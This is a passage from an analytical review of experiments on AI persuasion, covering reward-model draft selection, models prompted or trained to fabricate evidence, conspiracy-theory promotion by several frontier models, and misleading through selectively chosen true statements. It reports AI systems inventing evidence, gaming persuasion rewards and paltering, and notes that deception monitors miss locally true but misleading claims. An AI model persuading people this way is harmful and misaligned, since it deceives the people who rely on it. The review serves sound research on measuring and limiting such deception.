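The reward model started as GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues trained it to predict how people would respond to a conversation. The process had three steps:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off after every turn, so that a seven-turn conversation became seven training examples.
2. For each example, the model learned to predict how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. It also learned to predict the person's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. These extra tasks were there to stop the model from simply memorising its training data.
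3. In a live conversation, the reward model scored the chatbot's 12 drafts of each reply (20 in the third experiment) by their predicted effect on the person's opinion, and the participant saw only the winner.

None of these steps depends on whether a reply is true. All the training data came from participants, who couldn't check what the chatbot told them, and the accuracy scores were not used.

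Suppose the chatbot in the invented town drafts two replies to the commuter. In one it admits that traffic in the neighbouring town is only 3 per cent lower after two years, and in the other it claims that traffic is 40 per cent lower. The commuter reads whichever reply the reward model predicts will move them more. If it predicts 2 points for the honest reply and 4 for the false one, the commuter reads the false one.

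Even though the score ignored truth, accuracy would have stayed the same if true and false drafts had been equally likely to win. It fell slightly, so the winning drafts must have been a little less accurate than the rest. One plausible reason is that drafts with more claims tended to win and contained a higher proportion of mistakes.

Choosing between drafts also limits the harm a reward model can do, because it can't send a false claim that the chatbot hasn't drafted and doesn't change the chatbot itself. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less from the procedure because their drafts were too similar.

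### Whether the false claims did the persuading

In the most direct test, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama to act as an unscrupulous canvasser and make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than when the same model used the ordinary information prompt. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, but the interval runs from a loss of 1.74 to a gain of 0.28, so there may have been no real difference in persuasiveness.

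This is a weak test of whether lying persuades people, because the model made hardly any more false claims than it did with the ordinary prompt. About a quarter of its claims were already inaccurate with that prompt. Models in this experiment made about nine claims per conversation with the information prompt, so a rise of 2.51 percentage points amounts to one additional false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if each additional false claim had shifted opinion by a full point more than the true claim it replaced, the average effect would have risen by only about 0.2 points, which is within the interval.

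The accuracy scores also don't show whether a false claim was a deliberate invention or a mistake. Llama may have replaced some of its accidental errors with invented evidence, which would barely change its score. The instruction to lie gave Llama no large advantage, but a more skilful liar might do better.

The researchers also compared all the combinations of model, prompt and training. They found no sign in any of the experiments that combinations with more false claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. In the third experiment, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, but this increase was 0.30 points smaller (0.08 to 0.51) if the claim was false.

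The models differed in more than accuracy, so this result may not mean that false claims had almost no persuasive effect. Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation with the information prompt, more than half of them inaccurate, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made about 22. The reason may be unrelated to Grok-3's errors, such as how clearly it wrote. A similar problem affects part of the first experiment, where each false claim was associated with 3.45 points less persuasion than a true one. That difference is too large to be the effect of a single false claim, and it probably arose because the smallest models made many errors and also argued badly.

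Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans suggests that true and false claims are about equally persuasive, since both had roughly the same association with changes in opinion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the 13 groups of persuaders, compared with 89 per cent for all claims. Leaving out the false claims therefore made the prediction worse, when it should have improved it if only true claims persuaded people. With so few groups, though, one or two unusual ones could explain the difference.

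Participants in that study were also very bad at telling when they were hearing false claims. After each conversation, they rated how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between these ratings and the share of claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Participants who heard more claims tended to feel they had learned more, and this association was as strong for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones.

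If listeners can't tell the difference, a false claim should persuade them about as well as an equally plausible true one. The advantage of lying would then be a wider choice of claims. An honest chatbot in the invented town has to use the true figure, a 3 per cent fall in traffic, while a dishonest one can choose any figure the commuter will believe. This freedom helps a lot when the true facts are weak and much less when they are strong. The comparisons between prompts can't measure its effect, because the models in them mostly weren't told to use it.

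### What the false claims might have been worth

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be with the best available combination of model, prompt, personalisation and training. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured how far people's views had moved. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, it was 26.1 points. The selected conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent overall.

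If someone deleted all the false claims from these conversations without replacing them, that would remove about 6.8 claims (30 per cent of 22.5). At 0.30 points per claim, the figure from the comparison of prompts, the effect would fall by about 2.0 points, from 15.9 to 13.9.

Diminishing returns would make the loss smaller. On the logarithmic scale from the expert-human study, where going from about 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points, going from 22.5 claims to about 15.8 would cost:

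4.2 × log(22.5 ÷ 15.8) ÷ log(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.3 points

That would leave an effect of 14.6 points. By either calculation, the chatbot keeps about nine-tenths of its persuasive effect and is still far more persuasive than the average version in the study.

Both calculations assume that a false claim persuades as much as any other claim. The false claims may have been the most striking ones, in which case deleting them would reduce the persuasive effect by more. But to account for half of the 15.9 points, each false claim would have to contribute about 1.2 points, or four times the average. The loss would be smaller than 1.3 points if the chatbot could replace the false claims with true ones, though it might struggle to find another seven if it had already used the facts it could reliably get right.

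### Whether training can remove the tradeoff

Accuracy tended to fall when researchers and developers made models more persuasive without controlling for it. This tradeoff doesn't mean that a model has to make false claims to persuade people, or that making more of them would help. The severity of the problem also varies between models. In the expert-human study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

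A developer might therefore hope to keep the persuasiveness and train out the false claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with small Qwen models. The models played prosecutors in games based on real trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another language model played the juror and, after each of three rounds, reported how likely it was to convict. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any other evidence it cited as fabricated.

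The prosecutor models were first trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. When the juror began at a 10 per cent probability of convicting, the average shift rose from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six.

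That change is far bigger than the 2.2-point loss of accuracy from choosing between drafts. Reinforcement learning alters the model itself, so a trick that works becomes more common in later games. The fixed list of evidence probably contributed too, because a prosecutor who has used it all can add more only by making it up. By contrast, a model in a political conversation can usually find another true fact.

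Giving false information, misrepresenting the evidence, and pressing the juror to update their belief were among the tactics most strongly linked to the juror changing their mind. Some honest tactics, including logical argument, also had positive links. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could strengthen whichever ones the model happened to find first.

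Wei and colleagues found that explaining to the models which tactics were acceptable helped a little at the start. Fine-tuning them on honest example conversations helped more. For the smaller model, examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 45 per cent. But much of the benefit disappeared once training for persuasion alone resumed. In some cases a model correctly identified a tactic as forbidden in its written reasoning but still used it in its argument.

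Penalising forbidden tactics worked better. The researchers deducted 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic used in a game, so three types could cancel out the largest possible gain from persuading the sceptical juror. This reduced forbidden tactics by 57 per cent in the smaller model and 55 per cent in the larger one. But persuasion rose by only about 27 and 26 per cent, whereas training for persuasion alone had raised it by about three-quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one. Results on both measures were better when training started from the GPT-5.4-mini examples. Forbidden tactics fell by 72 and 61 per cent, and persuasion rose by 31 and 49 per cent.

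However, most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as threats and impersonating an authority. False information and misrepresentation were harder to remove, so the overall reduction makes the method look more effective against false claims than it was.

The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications. As persuasion training went on, the models became more likely to accept the same false statements as true, especially when asked during a game. Some fabrications were therefore probably errors that the model couldn't detect. But when extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, the number of forbidden tactics they used barely changed.

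People may respond to invented evidence differently than the AI juror did, so these effects may be larger or smaller with people. The penalties would also be harder to apply outside a courtroom game. Wei and colleagues could check every claim against a short list of evidence, but no such list exists for a conversation about taxes or immigration. A developer would have to run something like the GPT-4o fact-checker on each training conversation, and the model could learn to make false claims that the checker misses.

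## What a model gains when it is allowed to lie

Telling Llama to fabricate evidence was a weak test of how much lying helps a persuader. Costello and colleagues created a much larger contrast between honest and dishonest persuasion in their experiments on conspiracy theories. When they stopped allowing GPT-4o to lie in support of a theory, false claims fell from 23 per cent of its case to 6 per cent. Requiring the model to be truthful weakened its promotion of conspiracy theories much more than its debunking of them, which suggests that a persuader gains from lying mainly when the true evidence favours the other side.

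### Promoting and debunking with permission to lie

The four experiments had 3,996 American participants. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to promote or debunk the theory. This made the comparison fair, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of the theory. The researchers also fact-checked the theories and found that 91 per cent were false and only 2 per cent were true.

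GPT-4o did the persuading in the first three experiments. The first used a version with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. Both were allowed to invent evidence. The third used the standard version with a truth constraint. In the table, a claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 in an automated fact-check.

| Version of GPT-4o | Effect of promoting (points) | Effect of debunking (points) | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
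|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, lying allowed | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, truth constraint | 4.55 | 10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could lie, promoting a theory and debunking it worked about equally well. In the first experiment, the difference was 1.5 points in favour of promoting (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.0 in favour of debunking to 4.0 in favour of promoting). In the second, it was 1.0 points in favour of debunking, and the interval also included zero. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did almost nothing to stop the model from promoting the theory. The standard model tried to do so in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, the same share as the version without safeguards.

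Debunking did produce more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Part of that gap may exist because the average starting belief was 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise. But 10 points of extra room seems too little to explain a rate more than twice as high. Perhaps a good rebuttal can convince some people that a theory is false, whereas even a good argument for one convinces them only that it might be true.

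Participants didn't penalise the model for lying. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model's, and said they had heard more that was new to them. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after promotion than after debunking. The second experiment gave similar ratings. Invented evidence has an advantage on novelty because nobody can have heard it before. The promoting model was also building on suspicions people already had, while the debunking model had to challenge them, so dishonesty may not explain the promoting model's higher ratings.

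### Where the lost persuasion went

Under the truth constraint, promoting a theory still raised belief, but by only 4.55 points (2.51 to 6.58). In 14.8 per cent of these conversations, the model didn't promote the theory it was supposed to. It often started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these cases fell by 14.4 points on average. The 4.55-point average therefore reflects both weaker promotion and some accidental debunking.

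The two can be separated. If C is the average effect in the other 85.2 per cent of conversations, then:

0.852 × C + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

This gives C ≈ 7.8 points. Costello and colleagues report that the conversations in which the model did promote the theory had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, or 7.6 points, so the two calculations agree well.

The total loss was about 7.3 points, from 11.9 to 4.55. About 4.1 points (11.9 − 7.8) came from the model making a weaker case, and the other 3.3 (7.8 − 4.55) came from conversations in which it didn't make the case at all. So slightly more than half of the benefit of lying came from better arguments, and the rest came from being able to keep arguing for the assigned side.

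This split probably understates how much of the loss came from weaker arguments. The model likely gave up on the theories with the least true evidence behind them, and those conversations would have been less persuasive than the rest if it had carried on. If they had left belief unchanged, the average change would have been about 6.7 points, and weaker arguments would account for 5.2 of the 7.3 points lost. The calculation also leaves out the 3 per cent of conversations in which the standard model failed to promote the theory even with permission to lie.

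These comparisons are between separately recruited groups, and the researchers label the entire third experiment exploratory because they didn't preregister it. Its participants averaged 48 years old, compared with about 59 in the first two. Age probably doesn't explain the result, since older and younger people were about equally easy to persuade across all four experiments combined. A group that was harder to persuade in general should also have resisted debunking, but debunking's effect shrank by only 1.9 points.

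That smaller loss is uncertain. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals for the second and third experiments gives a range from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 1.2, so the truth constraint may have hurt debunking somewhat. It hurt promoting by about 5.4 points more than it hurt debunking, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 9.5. We can be fairly confident that losing permission to lie hurts the false side more, but much less confident about how much more.

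Besides forbidding lies, the constraint required the model to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion, which may have made it hedge or argue less forcefully. The debunking model had the same instruction and remained persuasive, but a cautious tone might hurt a weak case more than a strong one.

### Newer models

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. All had their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Three of them usually promoted the theory as instructed:

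| Model | Promoted when told to | Effect of promoting (points) | Effect of debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-5.2, by contrast, promoted the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and refused in most of the others. People it was supposed to persuade of a theory ended up believing it 14.0 points less, and only 3.6 per cent of the model's claims were false. The researchers hadn't given it a truth constraint, so its training must have had a similar effect.

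Results from the other three models suggest that lying more doesn't necessarily persuade more. The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half that of Gemini's or Grok's, yet Claude raised belief by at least as much as either. Claude may argue better than they do, and Gemini's average includes more conversations in which it didn't promote the theory. Still, if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, we would expect a model whose claims were nearly 90 per cent false to have a clear advantage over one whose claims were mostly accurate. A few well-chosen fabrications may be enough to make an argument persuasive when the rest of it is true.

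All three were also more persuasive than GPT-4o had been. They wrote about twice as much, roughly 2,580 words per conversation for the four models together, so they may have been more persuasive because of the amount of material as well as its quality.

A model that will lie about one subject may refuse to lie about another. Kowal, Timm and colleagues found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly any request. Claude's developers had evidently trained it to recognise some kinds of harmful persuasion, but it didn't reliably recognise promoting a conspiracy theory as one of them.

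### Why lying helps one side more than the other

The GPT-4o results fit a simple account. The gain from lying is the difference between two effects:

gain from lying = effect of the best case the listener will believe − effect of the best true case

When the model was allowed to lie, the best believable case for or against a conspiracy theory moved people by about 12 or 13 points. The best true case against one moved them by about 11 points, so lying added little. The best true case for one, when the model made one at all, moved them by about 8 points, and lying added about 4 or 5 more.

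In the invented town, a chatbot arguing for the driving charge would gain from exaggerating the 3 per cent fall in traffic, while a chatbot arguing against the charge can quote the accurate figure. Lying therefore helps the first chatbot more, even if both are equally prone to it.

The debunking models seldom used their permission to lie, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the second half of this account. Only 4.5 per cent of the standard model's claims were false when it was debunking. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found the same pattern with questions about science, logic and probability. They told GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to argue for an assigned answer and allowed them to give false information. The models made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations when the assigned answer was wrong, and in 7 per cent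 when it was right.

Models therefore tend to lie when they need to. That explains why forbidding lies weakens the true side so little, but adding lies could still make a strong true case more persuasive. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards debunked claims, its share of false claims was more than twice the standard model's, and it was no more persuasive, at 12.1 points against 12.9. This is only weak evidence that lies don't help a true case, because some of the false claims may have been mistakes, which wouldn't help a persuader the way a well-designed lie might.

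A second problem is that nearly all the theories were false, so promoting one almost always meant arguing for both a secret plot and something untrue. Plots may need invented evidence more than other claims do, because by definition the people involved have hidden the proof. Researchers could check this with real conspiracies that many people have forgotten or never heard of, such as the US Public Health Service's decision to leave hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee untreated for syphilis. If the account is right, a truth constraint should hardly weaken a model that promotes one of these. Only 2 per cent of the theories in the experiments were true, far too few to tell.

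### People who already know the answer

The participants were also all unsure, which may be why true and false conclusions were equally persuasive when the model could lie. Jones and colleagues tested people with a much wider range of confidence. Participants answered 30 two-option questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

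When the language model disagreed with people who were 50 per cent confident, it persuaded 83 per cent of those who had been wrong and 82 per cent of those who had been right, according to a statistical model fitted to 677 conversations. Among people who were 90 per cent confident, the figures were 77 and 60 per cent. The advantage of arguing for the truth was therefore about 1 percentage point in the first group and 17 in the second, almost entirely because confident people who were right were harder to mislead.

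The people in the conspiracy experiments fall at the lower end of that range. On the scale that Jones and colleagues used, 0 per cent confidence meant a pure guess. A belief rating of 75 out of 100 is halfway between complete uncertainty and complete certainty, so it corresponds to roughly 50 per cent confidence. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments was at or below that level, where we would expect the truth to have almost no advantage. Someone who is certain that the Moon landings happened would probably be much harder to persuade otherwise, even for a model allowed to invent anything.

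This protection has limits. Of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence, 45 per cent were wrong, and people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer. The truth also had no advantage when the adviser stated an answer without discussing it, so people seem to need to hear a bad argument before they can reject it.

Some falsehoods are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in more than half of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5. Across all the questions, the models gave in during 8 per cent of conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they had to defend a right one. GPT-4o behaved similarly under the truth constraint, but in these conversations the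 models were free to lie.

Jones and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the truth's advantage. The right answer was also the one the model would have given if asked, and models may argue better for what they would say anyway. If so, a model trained on false information might be just as effective at spreading it.

### Right and wrong answers in a paid quiz

Quiz experiments can measure how often people end up with the right answer, as well as how their opinions change. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people according to how many of ten questions they answered correctly. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer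 or the wrong one.

People chose the answer Claude argued for 89 per cent of the time when that answer was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of telling the truth, because most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. Those who took the quiz alone were correct 70.2 per cent of the time. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points from that baseline, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1.

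Deception looks slightly stronger on those figures, but it also had more answers it could change. Without persuasion, about 30 per cent of answers would have been wrong, and truthful persuasion corrected the equivalent of 41 per cent of them (12.2 ÷ 29.8). Deceptive persuasion turned wrong the equivalent of 22 per cent of the answers that would have been right (15.1 ÷ 70.2). By this measure, Claude was nearly twice as effective when telling the truth.

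A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 included questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy started at 75.3 per cent. Truthful persuasion raised it by 8.3 points, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5. By the same calculation, truthful persuasion corrected 34 per cent of wrong answers and deceptive persuasion made 23 per cent of right answers wrong.

The human persuaders, who were also trying to win money, raised accuracy by 7.8 points when truthful and lowered it by 7.8 when deceptive. People followed Claude more often than they followed the humans in both cases, by about 10 points when it was deceptive but only 3 or 4 when it was truthful. Claude had less room to outdo the humans when truthful, since people already followed a truthful human 85 per cent of the time.

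An older result is complicated by a similar difference in how much room deceptive and honest explanations had to change people's ratings. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes with a short explanation by GPT-3, and people could revise their ratings. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false ones.

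However, the researchers measured the size of the change, regardless of its direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but a deceptive one could move them down by 3. Lies will often cause larger changes by this measure simply because they contradict what people correctly believe. The comparison was also not preregistered.

Danry and colleagues' other comparison better shows what the invented reasons added. A false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation accounted for about 30 per cent of the total, and the rest came from people taking the AI's word for it. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the stated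 reason didn't logically support the conclusion.

### Why fabricated evidence did well in earlier tests

Some of the first research on AI persuasion suggested that lying helps. In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study with 3,832 participants. Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on less polarised subjects, such as whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Of the four prompts given to the models, the one that let them make up facts, statistics and sources was the most persuasive overall.

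The other prompts were instructions to make a compelling case, mix rhetorical techniques, or use logical reasoning, and none of them mentioned statistics or sources. The deceptive prompt both permitted lies and drew attention to evidence, and either difference could explain why it did best. A request for real statistics might have done just as well, given how well the information prompt later worked in political conversations.

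*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports a small experiment in which 33 people each had four short debates with GPT-4o-mini and read two ready-made arguments. In the most elaborate debate, one copy of the model planned how to appeal to the person's background and personality, a second supplied realistic statistics, inventing them if necessary, and a third wrote the reply. This changed people's opinions in the intended direction 51 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an argument written by a human. But the debate was also interactive and personalised, so the experiment can't show how much the invented statistics contributed. With only about 33 trials of each kind, the true gap could also be far smaller or larger than 19 points.

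Hackenburg and colleagues removed the main ambiguity in the 2024 test by comparing their fabrication prompt with another prompt that also asked for facts and evidence. They found no gain from fabrication. The conspiracy experiments don't necessarily contradict this, because the truth constraint changed the amount of lying far more than the fabrication prompt did.

A rough calculation shows how close the two results are. The standard GPT-4o made about 12.6 checkable claims per conversation, and the truth-constrained version made about 12.0. Applying the percentages for promoting gives about 2.9 false claims per conversation without the constraint and 0.7 with it. If the 2.2 fewer false claims explain the entire 4.1-point loss in conversations where the model kept promoting the theory, each false claim accounts for about 1.9 points. Llama's fabrication prompt added only about 0.2 false claims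 per conversation, which would add 0.4 points at that rate. The confidence interval for the prompt's effect reached a gain of 0.28.

The experiments' results therefore barely differ, and they differ in the direction we would expect. Most political questions have some true evidence on both sides, so a model should need invented evidence less than when it argues that the Moon landings were faked. The calculation is too rough to confirm this, because the two teams counted false claims differently and some of the 4.1 points may have come from a more cautious tone.

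### Lying to the same person repeatedly

A single conversation gives people little chance to discover that a persuader is unreliable. In the ten-question quiz, Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or roughly 14 points from first to last. Its success with right answers showed no clear decline. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while the human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

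Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount the models after noticing that they had argued for wrong answers. When someone had remained at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Stubborn people would be more likely to resist repeatedly, so the comparison could exaggerate the learning. But people who had resisted a human showed no such difference, which makes stubbornness alone an unlikely explanation.

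Jones and colleagues found that people needed more help than this. In one of their experiments, the model was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of. When people had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, the previously reliable model changed their minds 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one only 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the reliable model and 48 per cent for the unreliable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

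Without feedback, these people were much less likely to accept the model's false answers than its true ones in the first four conversations, but the false answers didn't make them trust it less later. The quiz-takers may have been more suspicious because they lost money whenever they believed a lie, whereas Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers.

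## Misleading people with true statements

The truth constraint cut false claims to about 6 per cent of GPT-4o's case for a conspiracy theory, but people still believed the theory more afterwards. A rule against false claims applies to each statement separately, so it doesn't stop a persuader from leading listeners to a false conclusion through its choice of which true statements to include, leave out or put side by side.

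### Accurate claims and false conclusions

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy was about as persuasive as promoting conversations overall. In that quarter, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment (compared with 13.6 for all promoting conversations), 11.5 in the second (compared with 11.9) and 5.12 in the third, where the truth constraint applied (compared with 4.55).

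The researchers only thought of this analysis afterwards, and each quarter contained only about 100 conversations. Accuracy also depended partly on which theory the person named. The Kennedy assassination probably gave the model more true facts that sound suspicious than chemtrails, the supposed chemicals in aircraft trails. A conversation can also have a high average accuracy despite containing an important lie. If 11 claims score 95 out of 100 and one completely invented claim scores 0, the average is still 87.

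The truth-constrained model is better evidence because it made only about 0.7 false claims per conversation. When it did promote the theory, belief rose by 7.8 points. At the earlier rough rate of 1.9 points per false claim, false claims would explain about 1.3 of those points, so true claims seem to account for most of the increase.

According to Costello and colleagues, the model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true claims to imply something false. For example, it is true that aircraft leave long white trails across the sky, and that governments have paid pilots to spray clouds with silver iodide to make rain. Together, these facts suggest that the trails come from this spraying, unless someone adds that the trails are mostly ice formed from water vapour in the exhaust.

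A fact-checker who rated those two claims one at a time would pass both, because each is locally true. Global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion, depends on all the relevant evidence, including what the persuader left out. Costello and colleagues expect AI systems that monitor for deception to have the same difficulty. Their constraint covered logical accuracy as well as true claims, but it didn't prevent the problem.

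Omission is one of several ways to mislead people with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways language models deceive, includes accurate quotations taken out of context and promises worded to imply more than they commit to. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models with a goal distort factual material, draws on research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret them.

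Ordinary training may make paltering, or misleading people with true statements, more common. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats paltering as one of four kinds of indifference to truth, along with empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. Training models on human feedback increased this indifference overall, and prompting them to reason step by step increased paltering. These results describe what models write and don't measure how well it persuades people.

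### Three findings out of ten

Suppose three out of ten studies found that charges like the one in the invented town reduce traffic in the long run, and the other seven found that they don't. The chatbot is trying to persuade the resident to support the charge, so it describes the three favourable studies accurately and doesn't mention the others.

To work out what the resident should conclude, we need some assumptions. Say that if charges work, each study has a 70 per cent chance of finding that they do, and if they don't work, a 30 per cent chance. The studies are independent, and the resident starts out thinking that either answer is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives:

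odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if charges work ÷ probability of the evidence if they don't)

Each favourable study multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, and each unfavourable one by 3/7. Someone who saw all ten would multiply the odds by (7/3)³ × (3/7)⁷ ≈ 0.034 and conclude there was a 3 per cent chance that charges work.

A trusting resident treats the three studies as a fair sample. The odds become (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, so the resident is 93 per cent confident that charges work. Everything the chatbot said was true and the resident's arithmetic was right, but the resident wrongly assumed that the chatbot would have mentioned unfavourable studies too.

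A suspicious resident has to consider how the chatbot chose which studies to show. If they know there are ten studies and think it would have shown the three most favourable whatever the others found, they have learned only that at least three of the ten were favourable. The chance of that is 99.8 per cent if charges work and 61.7 per cent if they don't, so the odds that charges work rise to only 1.6 to 1.

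| What the resident assumes | Odds that charges work | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The three studies are a fair sample | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| The chatbot picked the best three of ten | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| The chatbot showed every favourable study out of ten | 0.034 to 1 | 3% |

Suspicion removes most of the false confidence, but to reach the truth, the resident has to know that the chatbot would have shown a fourth favourable study if there had been one. Mild suspicion has little effect. A resident who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the chatbot picked the best three studies, and a 90 per cent chance that it picked three at random, is still 83 per cent confident.

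The problem gets worse as the amount of available evidence grows. Suppose there are 100 studies, 30 of them favourable, and a chatbot shows a resident ten of the 30. A trusting resident would be more than 99.9 per cent confident that charges work. A suspicious one should stay at about 50 per cent, because with 100 studies to choose from, the chatbot could almost certainly have found ten favourable ones even if charges didn't work. Real studies are rarely independent, so even a trusting person shouldn't become quite that sure. But a language model can draw on a vast number of facts, and on most political questions it can keep finding true ones that support its side.

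### Why silence doesn't give a chatbot away

Economists have an argument that selective disclosure should fail. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman on commission who can conceal any of several facts about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If the buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be, the salesman does best by revealing everything.

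In the invented town, a resident who reasoned this way would hear that traffic fell by 12 per cent in the first year and wonder about the second. If the chatbot left out the second-year figure, they would assume that the whole reduction had disappeared. The chatbot would then do better to admit that traffic was still down by 3 per cent.

A salesman conceals a fact only if the buyer will think at least as well of the product without knowing it, so buyers never underestimate products. If they sometimes overestimated them, their estimates would be too high on average. But buyers who understand the salesman's strategy are right on average, so they don't overestimate products either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing facts.

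Hardly any of the conditions hold in a chat with a language model. Milgrom's buyer knows that every reported fact is true, but the resident can't check the facts during the conversation and usually doesn't know whether the chatbot is allowed to lie.

Milgrom's buyer can also tell when the salesman is hiding something, because the buyer can in effect verify that the salesman has reported everything. A resident can't know what was in a model's training data. The second-year traffic figure may not have been there, in which case the model didn't hide it and a resident who assumed the worst would be wrong. Milgrom suggested studying this kind of uncertainty but didn't pursue it.

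The argument also holds only if the buyer can take in all the facts. Milgrom found that when the buyer can absorb only some of them, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, but learns only that none of the hidden facts is more favourable than the least favourable one shown. The resident who ended up at 62 per cent was in roughly this position.

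Finally, people have to be sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a single conversation with a chatbot doesn't provide.

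People in the conspiracy experiments don't seem to have been very suspicious either. In the first experiment, they rated the model's bias from −2 (unbiased) to 2 (biased). The model that promoted the theory scored 0.14 and the one that debunked it scored 0.19, so people rated them about equally biased, even though the share of false claims was more than twice as high for the model that promoted the theory.

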